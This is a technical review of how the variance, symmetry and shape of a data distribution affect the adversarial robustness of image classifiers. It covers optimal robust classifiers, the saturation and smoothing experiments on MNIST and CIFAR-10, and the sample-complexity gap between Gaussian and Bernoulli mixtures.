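# How the Variance, Symmetry and Shape of a Data Distribution Affect Classifier Robustness

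## What robustness, variance and symmetry mean

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers, called features, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and the output is a label such as "cat" or "dog". A training algorithm adjusts the function's parameters to fit a set of labelled examples. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes as chains of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function.

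An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) call using such inputs an evasion attack, to distinguish it from a poisoning attack, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. A classifier is robust if such small changes rarely alter its answer. How robust a classifier can be depends partly on the data distribution, meaning how likely different inputs are in each class.

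### Perturbation size and accuracy

The perturbation δ is the list of numbers that the attacker adds to an input with d features. Its ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, max |δᵢ|. If the attacker shifts all d features by ε, the ℓ∞ norm is ε but the ℓ2 norm is ε√d, so the gap between them grows with the number of features. For example, shifting each of three features by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.17. The perturbation budget, also written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm.

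Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the worst change within the budget. For example, a classifier with one feature might answer "positive" above 0 and "negative" below. If the test set has five positive inputs at −0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0, and five negative inputs at −0.4, −0.8, −1.1, −1.6 and −2.2, the classifier mislabels only the input at −0.3, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can push the inputs at 0.2 and −0.4 across the threshold, which leaves seven correct answers and a robust accuracy of 70%.

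The gap is often wider on real images. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 of the pixel range, compared with more than 99% accuracy for a network that faces no attacker.

Two differences in convention matter when comparing studies. First, some researchers set no budget and instead report how large a change the attacker needed, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. Second, some studies count an error when the classifier's output on the changed input differs from the original input's label, while others compare that output with the changed input's true label. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) opens with the true-label definition but proves its theorems using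 the original-label one. The two definitions agree as long as the budget is too small to change an input's true class.

### Attacks and adversarial training

Finding the worst possible change to a neural network's input is usually infeasible, so attackers search for a bad one. The standard search is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work. It uses the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Starting from a random point within the budget, the attacker repeats the step

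x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) ).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and α for the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each feature to raise the loss, and Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest allowed point.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. The aim is to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

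where E is the average over the data. At each step the algorithm attacks the current batch of inputs, then updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way against the strongest attacks they tried.

Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. Mądry and colleagues tested how loose the bound might be by restarting a gradient-based attack 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. It cannot exclude rare perturbations that such attacks miss.

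### Variance, covariance and mixtures

The mean μ of a feature is its average value. Its variance σ² is the average squared distance from that mean, E[(x − μ)²], and its standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance. For several features, the covariance matrix Σ has their variances on its diagonal. Its other entries, E[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ)], are positive when features i and j tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

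A feature's variance can be measured within one class or over the whole dataset, and the two values can differ greatly. Suppose a feature has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.04 within each. If the classes are equally common, its variance over the whole dataset is 1.04. Nearly all of that variance comes from the distance between the class means, so a statement that "low variance" helps or harms robustness is incomplete unless its author specifies which variance.

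Most of the theory concerns two kinds of artificial data. In a Gaussian mixture, each class (or each part of a class) is a bell-shaped cluster with its own mean and covariance. The cluster is spherical when all features have the same variance and no two are correlated, so that its covariance matrix is σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. In a Bernoulli mixture, every feature takes one of two values, with probabilities that depend on the class. For example, a pixel might be white with probability 0.7 in one class and 0.3 in the other. Although neither kind of data looks much like a photograph, theorists use them because they can write down the best possible classifier and calculate how well it performs under attack.

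### The best classifier, with and without an attacker

Take two classes, + and −. Let p₊(x) and p₋(x) be their probability densities, each weighted by how common the class is, and let A be the set of inputs that a classifier labels +. Its error on unaltered data is

R(A) = ∫ p₊(x) dx over the points outside A + ∫ p₋(x) dx over the points in A.

The Bayes-optimal classifier minimises R, so no other classifier has higher clean accuracy on the same distribution. Each point x contributes to R separately, so it picks the more probable class at every point, predicting + wherever p₊(x) > p₋(x).

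An attacker changes the sum. A − input now produces an error if it lies in A or anywhere within ε of A, and a + input produces one if it lies within ε of the region outside A. Writing S^ε for the set S together with all points within ε of it, and Aᶜ for everything outside A, the error under attack is

R_ε(A) = ∫ p₊(x) dx over (Aᶜ)^ε + ∫ p₋(x) dx over A^ε.

The optimal robust classifier, which many papers call the adversarial Bayes classifier, minimises R_ε. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, give general conditions under which it exists. Finding it is harder than finding the Bayes-optimal classifier because the label at one point affects the loss at every input that an adversary can perturb to that point, so the labels can't be chosen separately.

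In one dimension, if p₊ and p₋ are continuous, the Bayes-optimal boundary sits where p₊(x) = p₋(x). For a robust boundary a with + on its right, Frank derives the condition p₊(a + ε) = p₋(a − ε). Only + inputs above a + ε and − inputs below a − ε remain correctly classified under attack. Moving the boundary slightly to the right loses some correct classifications of + inputs and gains some of − inputs, and at the best position the two effects balance. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, much as in the Bayes rule, one can obtain an optimal robust classifier by picking the more probable class after an optimal attacker has moved the data.

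The distribution determines whether the two classifiers coincide. For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same variance and different means, both boundaries lie at the midpoint between the means, as long as ε is no more than half the distance between the means. Robustness then requires no loss of clean accuracy. If ε is larger, a classifier that always gives the same answer does at least as well under attack as any other.

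Frank finds a different result for Gaussian classes with the same mean and different variances. Both classifiers assign the middle of the line to the narrow class, but they can disagree substantially about where the middle ends. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, equally common classes and ε = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

| Classifier | Answers "narrow class" when | Clean error | Error under attack |
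|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | \|x\| < 1.36 | 34% | 52% |
| Optimal robust | \|x\| < 2.35 | 39% | 46% |

Under attack, the Bayes-optimal classifier does worse than always giving the same answer, which would be wrong half the time. The optimal robust classifier does barely better than that under attack, and its clean accuracy is five percentage points lower than the Bayes-optimal classifier's.

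### Two meanings of "symmetry"

The word "symmetric" has two senses in this literature. It can describe classes whose spreads match, in the strict case because they have the same covariance. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) uses the word this way. It can also describe a single distribution whose two sides mirror each other around its mean. Xiong and colleagues define symmetry in this second sense, although their survey also covers work that relies on the first.

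Neither property implies the other. The two Gaussian classes in the table above are both mirror-symmetric, but their variances differ by a factor of four, so they are not symmetric classes. Two right-skewed distributions can have identical covariances, which makes them symmetric classes even though neither is mirror-symmetric. Since every Gaussian is mirror-symmetric, mirror symmetry cannot explain why some pairs of Gaussian classes allow robust classification and others do not, but matching spread might.

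### Three causes of vulnerability

A vulnerable classifier does not by itself reveal what went wrong, and the remedy depends on the cause.

A lack of robustness may come from the data distribution itself. In the milder case, the Bayes-optimal classifier is vulnerable to attack, but another classifier is robust and only slightly less accurate on clean data. In the severe case, even the optimal robust classifier has a high error under attack, and no amount of data or computing power will help. The severe case can result from concentration of measure, the tendency of some high-dimensional distributions to place nearly all points close to any set of substantial probability.

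Even when a distribution allows a robust classifier, training on too few samples can produce one that is accurate on clean data but not robust. This is because the sample complexity, the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy, can be higher for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.

Finally, the training method may miss a robust classifier even when the data is sufficient to identify one. Bubeck and colleagues split this possibility in two, for a total of four hypotheses. Either finding the robust classifier is computationally intractable, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. A better training algorithm would solve the problem only in the second case.

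These causes are hard to separate on real photographs because nobody knows the true distribution, which is needed to compute either optimal classifier. Researchers can avoid this problem by using artificial data with a known distribution. If the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust on that data but a trained network is not, the distribution is not the cause, and researchers can add training samples to see whether the network remains fragile. A fragile Bayes-optimal classifier is weaker evidence about the distribution, because a slightly less accurate classifier might still be robust.

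### What the literature covers

Xiong and colleagues provide the broadest survey of research on data and robustness. In May 2023, they searched leading venues in machine learning, computer vision, computational linguistics and security. They found 4,359 distinct papers, judged 71 of them relevant, and added six more from the reference lists of those 71. They sort the 77 papers by eight properties of data: number of samples, dimensionality, distribution, density, concentration, separation between classes, label quality, and properties specific to one domain, such as how quickly pixel values change across an image.

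The text divides the work on distributions into three groups of papers. The first group shows that robustness depends on the type of distribution. For example, Gaussian mixtures can require more samples than Bernoulli mixtures. The second looks for properties that help or harm robustness, mainly the variance of features and whether it matches across classes. The third tries to transform data, or the features a network computes internally, into a more favourable distribution. The text discusses only eight papers under this heading, so general claims about distribution shape rest on limited evidence.

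Xiong and colleagues also found a mismatch between theory and experiment. Most formal proofs assume simple synthetic data, such as uniform distributions or mixtures of Gaussians or Bernoullis, often with the same properties in every class, while most experiments use images. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms suit images reasonably well, but they poorly measure what an attacker can do to malware, where features are often binary and many changes would break the program. Xiong and colleagues also found no reliable way to estimate which type of distribution a real dataset resembles. Researchers mostly rely on informal comparison. For example, they treat MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as closer to a Bernoulli mixture than to a Gaussian one because its pixels are mostly close to black or white.

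## The same task can be robust in one distribution and fragile in another

The best clean accuracies of undefended networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs differ by less than three percentage points. Under attack, the difference is far larger. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training gives 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on MNIST, even though the ℓ∞ budget on MNIST is 0.3, about ten times the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10.

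One explanation is that recognising photographs is a harder task. Another is that robustness may depend on the distribution of the pixel values, even when the task stays the same. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) investigated this second explanation in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, using a mathematical example and a series of experiments in which they altered the images but kept the labels.

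### An invertible map can destroy robustness

Let T be an invertible map that turns each input x into a new input T(x) with the same label. If h* is the Bayes-optimal classifier on the original data, a classifier for the new data can undo T and then apply h*, which gives the same error. No classifier can do better on the new data, because applying T to the original inputs and then using that classifier would beat h* on the original data. The Bayes error, meaning the clean error of the Bayes-optimal classifier, is therefore the same in both distributions.

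The argument fails when an attacker can perturb the inputs, because T need not preserve distances. The attacker's budget applies to the transformed inputs, and a small change to a transformed input may correspond to a large change to the original.

Ding and colleagues illustrate this with inputs drawn uniformly from the d-dimensional unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ. Suppose first that the label is 1 when the first feature, x₁, is greater than 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The Bayes-optimal classifier thresholds x₁ at 1/2 and makes no mistakes on clean data. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change its prediction only if x₁ lies within ε of 1/2, which happens with probability 2ε, so the robust error is 2ε.

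Now suppose that the label is 1 when the sum S = x₁ + … + x_d exceeds d/2. The Bayes error is still zero, and each label still covers half the cube, so an invertible map can turn the first problem into the second. But the attacker can move S by dε by adding ε to every feature or subtracting it from every feature. The classifier's prediction stays the same under every such attack only if S is at least dε from d/2.

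Chebyshev's inequality limits how often that happens. It states that a quantity with variance V lies at a distance of t or more from its mean with probability at most V/t². The variances of independent features add up, and no feature that stays between 0 and 1 can have a variance above 1/4, so the variance of S is at most d/4. This gives

P(|S − d/2| ≥ dε) ≤ (d/4) / (dε)² = 1/(4dε²),

and the robust error is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²).

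A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3072. At ε = 8/255, the robust error is 6.3% for the first labelling and at least 91.7% for the second. Using the variance of a uniform feature, 1/12, raises the second labelling's lower bound to 97.2%. The standard deviation of S is 16 and the attacker can move S by about 96, so almost no input is safe.

The labellings differ in how many features the label depends on. When one feature decides the label, an attacker gains nothing by changing the other 3,071, but thousands of tiny changes in the same direction add up if the label depends on a sum of the features.

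Both error figures describe the Bayes-optimal classifier under attack, not the optimal robust classifier. In the second problem, a classifier that always gives the same answer would be wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker does. The example proves that clean and robust error can differ completely, but it does not measure the best robustness that each distribution allows. It also does not show how far real images behave this way, which the experiments address.

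### Smoothing digits and saturating photographs

Unlike MNIST's mostly black or white pixels, CIFAR-10 values spread across the whole range. Ding and colleagues pushed each dataset towards the other.

Smoothing an MNIST image replaces each pixel with the larger of its original value and the average of a small square of pixels around it. The white strokes stay white but gain a grey fringe, which grows with the width s of the square. A binarised version of MNIST has every pixel rounded to 0 or 1.

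To saturate a CIFAR-10 image, they applied this formula to every colour value x:

x̂ = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2.

The saturation level p controls the strength of the transformation. Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, levels above 2 push values towards 0 or 1, and level ∞ rounds them to 0 or 1. Level 1 pulls values towards mid-grey. For example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.52 at level 1, 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16. High saturation increases some differences between values and reduces others. At level 16, values of 0.4 and 0.6 move apart to 0.09 and 0.91, but values of 0.6 and 0.9 move closer together, to 0.91 and 0.99.

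Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version. This matters because a network trained on ordinary photographs might fail on saturated ones merely because they look unfamiliar. They used LeNet5, a small image network, for the digits and a much deeper one, a wide residual network with 28 layers, for the photographs. The attack was projected gradient descent, with 40 steps at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 10 steps at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their 2019 measurements include the following:

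| Version of the data | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed (s = 5) | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed (s = 8) | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
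| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, level 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, level ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Ding and colleagues give slightly different values for level 16 in their discussion. There, robust accuracy rises from 43.2% at level 2 to 79.7% at level 16, while the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy falls from 85.4% to 80.0%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument. Robust accuracy nearly doubled, while standard training lost only about two points of clean accuracy.

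On MNIST, smoothing had the opposite effect. Standard training stayed within half a point of its original accuracy, but robust accuracy fell by 12 points between the original digits and the most heavily smoothed ones.

Ding and colleagues also measured how often the network's answer stayed the same under attack, whether or not it was right. At level 16, it stayed the same in 98.4% of cases, so nearly all of that network's errors under attack were errors it also made on unaltered images.

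They attribute the fall in standard accuracy beyond level 64 to lost information. This is possible at level ∞, where many different images become identical. At any finite level, however, the saturation formula is invertible, so the best possible standard accuracy cannot change. Unless the software rounded the transformed values, the fall from 95.0% to 89.6% at level 64 must come from training, because the remaining differences between pixels are too small for the network to use well.

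### Why black-and-white pixels are easy to defend

Projected gradient descent can miss adversarial examples, so Ding and colleagues also used a training method that provides a guarantee. The method, which Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2018, calculates an upper bound on the loss over every permitted perturbation and trains the network to reduce that bound. Researchers can use the bound to certify an image, which means proving that no attack within the budget can change the network's answer. On binarised MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the network had a robust error of at most 3.00% and a clean accuracy of 97.65%. On the original digits, the same method could only guarantee a robust error of at most 37.70%.

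Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification is a simple way to defend binarised digits. As *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, a model that does this is unaffected by ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.5, because rounding restores the original binary image exactly. Rounding also has little effect on accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

Rounding also accounts for much of the CIFAR-10 result. The original colour values come in 256 steps, and none is exactly 0.5. Level 8 moves the two nearest values, 127/255 and 128/255, to about 0.37 and 0.63, and every other value ends up further from 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, cannot push any of them across 0.5, so a network that rounds its inputs to 0 or 1 would be immune. Its robust accuracy would equal the clean accuracy of standard training on fully binarised photographs,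 which is 80.3%.

The adversarially trained networks reached almost exactly this level. From level 8 upwards, their clean accuracy stayed between 79.5% and 80.4%, and their robust accuracy was at most two or three points lower. A network a quarter as wide showed the same pattern, with 76.4% clean accuracy after adversarial training at level 16 and 76.5% after standard training on binarised photographs. These figures suggest that the networks relied on little besides which side of mid-grey each value was on, although Ding and colleagues did not check this. The calculation also makes the conclusion depend less on the strength of the 2019 attack. A better attack might break the networks they trained, but about 80% robust accuracy is still achievable on these versions.

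This immunity holds only if the attacker acts after the saturation. If a defender saturates incoming photographs, the attacker can alter each one before it is saturated, and values near mid-grey can flip. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports results for a related defence, which reduced CIFAR-10 images to 50 colours. With adversarial retraining, robust accuracy was nearly 100% on the training images but at most 50% on test images.

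Rounding can also make a classifier too insensitive. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance* includes pairs of MNIST images that a person would read as different digits but become identical after rounding, so the model gives both the same label with high confidence. High robust accuracy at a large budget is therefore not always desirable, because some changes within the budget alter what the image shows.

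### How the 2019 figures have held up

The 37.70% error on original MNIST was due more to the training method than to the data. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained and compared the main methods of certified training, which optimise for provable robustness. The best method certified 93.95% of original MNIST test images at the same budget of 0.3, an error of about 6%. The distribution of the digits had not changed, so it cannot explain most of the gap between 37.70% and 3.00%, though about three points of that gap remain.

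Even the 6% may be slightly optimistic. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers in this field, including Mao and colleagues, commonly tune their training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images from CIFAR-10 instead, every method did worse.

The contrast between digits and photographs has held up better. Mao and colleagues' best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 35.4%. Kaulen and colleagues found only marginal progress at this budget since interval bound propagation, the leading family of methods, appeared in 2018. These methods compute the range of values each layer can produce when the input varies within the budget. The slow progress is consistent with an obstacle in the data, but it could equally reflect a weakness all the methods share.

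Stronger attacks also give similar results on the unmodified datasets. Mao and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and measured 93.8% robust accuracy on MNIST and 35.9% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower than the 43.2% reported by Ding and colleagues, but the network was also different. No published study appears to have repeated the smoothing and saturation experiments with stronger attacks or larger networks, so the values for intermediate versions, such as level 4, come only from the original attack.

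### Exposure, edges and the choice of task

Saturation is an artificial change, but cameras and image software also alter pixel values. Ding and colleagues tested gamma correction, a common exposure adjustment that replaces each pixel value x with x^γ, brightening the image when γ is below 1 and darkening it when γ is above 1. They trained and tested networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with γ between 0.6 and 1.4. Clean accuracy stayed almost the same under standard training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely under adversarial training. The same training method may therefore achieve a higher or lower robustness score on photographs taken in different light.

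The second test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Running an edge detector over the pictures produced another version with only black-and-white outlines.

| Version | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

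Edge detection discards information, and standard accuracy fell by more than four points, but robust accuracy rose by 21 points. Researchers often adopt a "harder" dataset when an old one becomes too easy, but a dataset that is harder to classify can be easier to defend. The same training method would look much more successful against attacks on the edge version than on the greyscale version.

The pixel distribution isn't the only influence. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, kept the images the same and changed the task. They blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. For each task they trained 20 networks in each of three architectures, using the same initial weights for both tasks. They measured robustness as

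R = (1 / (0.3 · f(0))) ∫₀^0.3 f(ε) dε,

where f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε. Dividing by the clean accuracy f(0) prevents the easier task from looking more robust merely because it starts higher, and R = 1 means that the attack has no effect. Robustness still differed between the two tasks.

Kunhardt and colleagues used standard training and an attack that takes only one gradient step, so their result concerns how quickly undefended networks fail against a weak attacker. They did not measure how much robustness adversarial training could achieve on each task. Still, their result suggests that the difference in robustness between MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes from at least both what the images look like and what the network has to recognise in them.

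### Explanations that Ding and colleagues tested

Saturation pushes images towards the corners of the cube of possible pixel values. Ding and colleagues first considered whether this protects the images by leaving the attacker less room. An attacker can move a pixel at 0.5 up or down by ε, but can only move a pixel at 1 down. For an image with d pixel values, the attacker can choose from a box of volume (2ε)^d if every value is at least ε from both 0 and 1, but only ε^d if every value is at 0 or 1.

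In 3,072 dimensions, the average volume shrinks by a factor of about 2^2988 between original and fully saturated CIFAR-10. Most of this shrinkage comes too late to explain the gain in robustness. Almost the entire gain occurs between saturation levels 2 and 16, where the volume shrinks by a factor of only 2^303. From level 16 to level ∞ it shrinks by a factor of 2^2685, yet robust accuracy barely changes.

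Ding and colleagues also directly tested whether saturated images are robust because the limits on pixel values leave the attacker less room to change them. They let the attacker use pixel values below 0 and above 1, which gives the same amount of room on every image. Robust accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.1% on binarised MNIST and changed by no more than 0.3 points on the other versions they tested. The extra room barely helped the attack, so a shortage of room cannot explain why saturated images were robust.

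They then examined the distance between classes. For each image, they averaged the ℓ2 distance to the nearest 10% of images from other classes. For each class, they then averaged the lowest 10% of these values to focus on the images closest to other classes. They chose ℓ2 because the ℓ∞ distance between two images is nearly always close to 1, since at least one dark pixel in one image coincides with a bright pixel in the other.

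This distance generally rose and fell with robust accuracy. To see whether it was the cause, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of original and binarised MNIST with the formula α(x − 0.5) + 0.5, choosing α so that the distance matched that of smoothed MNIST. They then compared robust accuracy at equal distances:

| Distance between classes | Smoothed MNIST | Original MNIST, lower contrast | Binarised MNIST, lower contrast |
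|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% (s = 3) | 94.6% (α = 0.970) | 98.6% (α = 0.821) |
| 7.01 | 90.3% (s = 4) | 95.5% (α = 0.955) | 98.6% (α = 0.809) |
| 6.85 | 89.6% (s = 5) | 94.9% (α = 0.932) | 98.5% (α = 0.790) |

The binarised digits were seven to nine points more robust than the smoothed ones at the same distance between classes. Original MNIST was also more robust than the most lightly smoothed version, even though its classes are closer together.

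Rounding is again a likely reason. At α = 0.79, the two pixel values in the binarised digits are about 0.1 and 0.9, so a change of 0.3 still can't move either past the midpoint. In the smoothed digits, the attacker can move any grey pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across it. The average distance between images does not reflect this difference. Rounding cannot be the whole explanation, since it does not obviously account for the effects of gamma correction or the difference between saturation levels 1 and 2.

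Xiong and colleagues describe the smoothing experiment as a move from a cube-like distribution to a sphere-like one. The idea comes from Ding and colleagues, who show that accurate classifiers are vulnerable on both a uniform cube and a uniform ball, with a weaker bound for the cube. But they suggest only that this "may partially explain" the contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they did not measure how closely either dataset resembles a cube or a ball.

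Network size was another possible explanation. Suppose one class lies on a sphere in n dimensions and the other on a larger sphere around it. Common networks have decision boundaries made of flat pieces, which must fit into the gap between the spheres. If the outer radius is r times the inner radius, a theorem in geometry implies that a convex boundary with mirror symmetry through the centre needs at least e^(n/(2r²)) pieces. In 100 dimensions, that is about 270,000 pieces for r = 2 and more than 10¹⁵ for r = 1.2. A robust boundary must also stay a distance of ε from both spheres. This narrows the usable gap, so robustness may require a larger network than clean accuracy does.

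The MNIST experiments support this up to a point. A LeNet5 with an eighth of the usual width reached 98.8% clean accuracy on the original digits after standard training, but only 87.1% robust accuracy after adversarial training. At the usual width, robust accuracy rose to 95.1%, and quadrupling that width brought no further gain. But extra width did not compensate for smoothing. On the most heavily smoothed digits, the best network of any width reached 86.9% robust accuracy, slightly less than the smallest network achieved on the originals.

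On CIFAR-10, widening the network improved robustness mainly on the training images. From the narrowest network to the widest, robust accuracy rose from 32.4% to 90.3% on the original training images, but only from 35.0% to 43.2% on test images, with a peak of 45.5% at the middle width. The widest network was large enough to fit the training data robustly, so a shortage of training images is a more plausible cause of its low robust accuracy on test images than insufficient network size.

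To test this, Ding and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images and on the full training sets. Robust accuracy on MNIST levelled off at 27,000 images, so more images would probably not make the smoothed versions as robust as the original. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was still rising with the full training set. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites later work, using large sets of synthetic images, in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also grew with the amount of data, as well as with network size.

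Sample count cannot explain the whole pattern, because every version of CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images, yet robust accuracy ranges from 33.0% to 79.9%. The versions may differ in how many images they require. Ding and colleagues found that larger training sets had different effects on binarised MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10, although both datasets are binary. If rounding neutralises the attack on both, the remaining problem is ordinary learning from binary images, which plausibly requires more examples for photographs than for digits.

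## Why Gaussian data can need more training samples than binary data

A distribution can allow a robust classifier but require extra training samples to learn it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this happens for a Gaussian mixture. They also found that a comparable Bernoulli mixture doesn't require the extra samples, which may help explain why MNIST digits are easier to defend than CIFAR-10 photographs.

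### One sample for clean accuracy, many for robust accuracy

In the Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has d features and comes from a spherical Gaussian with mean yθ and variance σ². The learner does not know the vector θ. The ℓ2 norm of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise can be far larger than this signal, because σ may grow in proportion to d^(1/4).

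A simple learning method averages yᵢxᵢ over the n training samples and scales the result to an ℓ2 norm of 1 to get a weight vector w. The classifier labels a new input x by the sign of w·x, so the score y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is correct. Each entry of the average contains noise with variance σ²/n, which lowers the mean score to about √d / √(1 + σ²/n). The score has a standard deviation of σ.

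If σ = d^(1/4)/2 and d is large, the mean score after training on a single sample is about four standard deviations above zero, so the clean error is below 0.01%.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is about 0.8ε√d when w is mostly noise. This damage grows as √d, but the one-sample score grows only as d^(1/4), so the attacker wins in high dimensions. Averaging more samples raises the score until it exceeds the damage. That takes a number of samples roughly proportional to ε²σ², and therefore to ε²√d. At ε = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

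| Features (d) | Samples for 1% clean error | Samples for 1% error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 | 10 |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 60 |
| 10⁸ | 1 | about 510 |

With 10,000 features, the one-sample classifier gets nearly every clean input right and nearly every attacked input wrong.

Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of samples needed that applies to every learning algorithm. If n is at most ε²σ²/(8 log d), the expected error under attack is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as always giving the same answer. Since σ² grows as √d, this bound grows as ε²√d/log d, which matches the averaging method's requirement except for the logarithm and constant factors.

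The proof treats θ as random, with each entry drawn from a standard Gaussian. After n samples, the learner's best estimate of θ is

m = n/(n + σ²) × (the average of yᵢxᵢ).

Given the training data, a new + input follows a Gaussian centred on m, and a new − input follows one centred on −m with the same variance. If no entry of m is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every + input and add it to every − input. Both classes then follow the same Gaussian centred on zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time. With few samples, the entries of m are small because their variance is n/(n + σ²). The logarithm appears because even the largest of the d entries must be within ε for this attack to work.

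This attack uses only the training data, so the same perturbation works against every algorithm trained on that data. Similarly, adversarial examples for one neural network often transfer to others.

The theorem describes how the required number of samples grows with d, but it does not give a useful minimum for a particular image dataset. For d = 3072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with σ = d^(1/4) and ε = 1/4, the lower limit is about 0.05 samples, which any training set exceeds.

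Robust classification is still possible under the theorem, since a classifier that uses the true θ as its weights is highly robust in this model. With 10,000 features whose means are ±1, its average score under attack at ε = 0.5 is ten standard deviations above zero. The only obstacle is having too few samples to estimate θ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that prior knowledge could reduce the number of samples needed, because the limit applies to algorithms that must work for most values of θ. The design of an image network already includes some of this knowledge.

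### Why rounding removes the gap for binary data

In the Bernoulli model, every entry of θ is +1 or −1. Each feature xᵢ equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. A small τ makes the features nearly random, and Schmidt and colleagues let τ shrink in proportion to d^(−1/4). Rescaling the features so that their class means are ±1 gives them a standard deviation of about 1/(2τ), which grows as d^(1/4), just as σ does in the Gaussian model.

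One sample is again enough for high clean accuracy. With 10,000 features that each match the class's usual value about 62% of the time, the bound guarantees a clean error of at most 1% with near certainty.

The Gaussian and binary models differ under attack. With binary data, rounding undoes the attack, as it does on binarised MNIST. Here it works at any budget below 1, so the one-sample classifier makes no more errors than it would without an attacker. This holds even when the budget exceeds the distance between the class means. With τ = 0.12, for example, a feature averages +0.24 in one class and −0.24 in the other, a distance of only 0.48.

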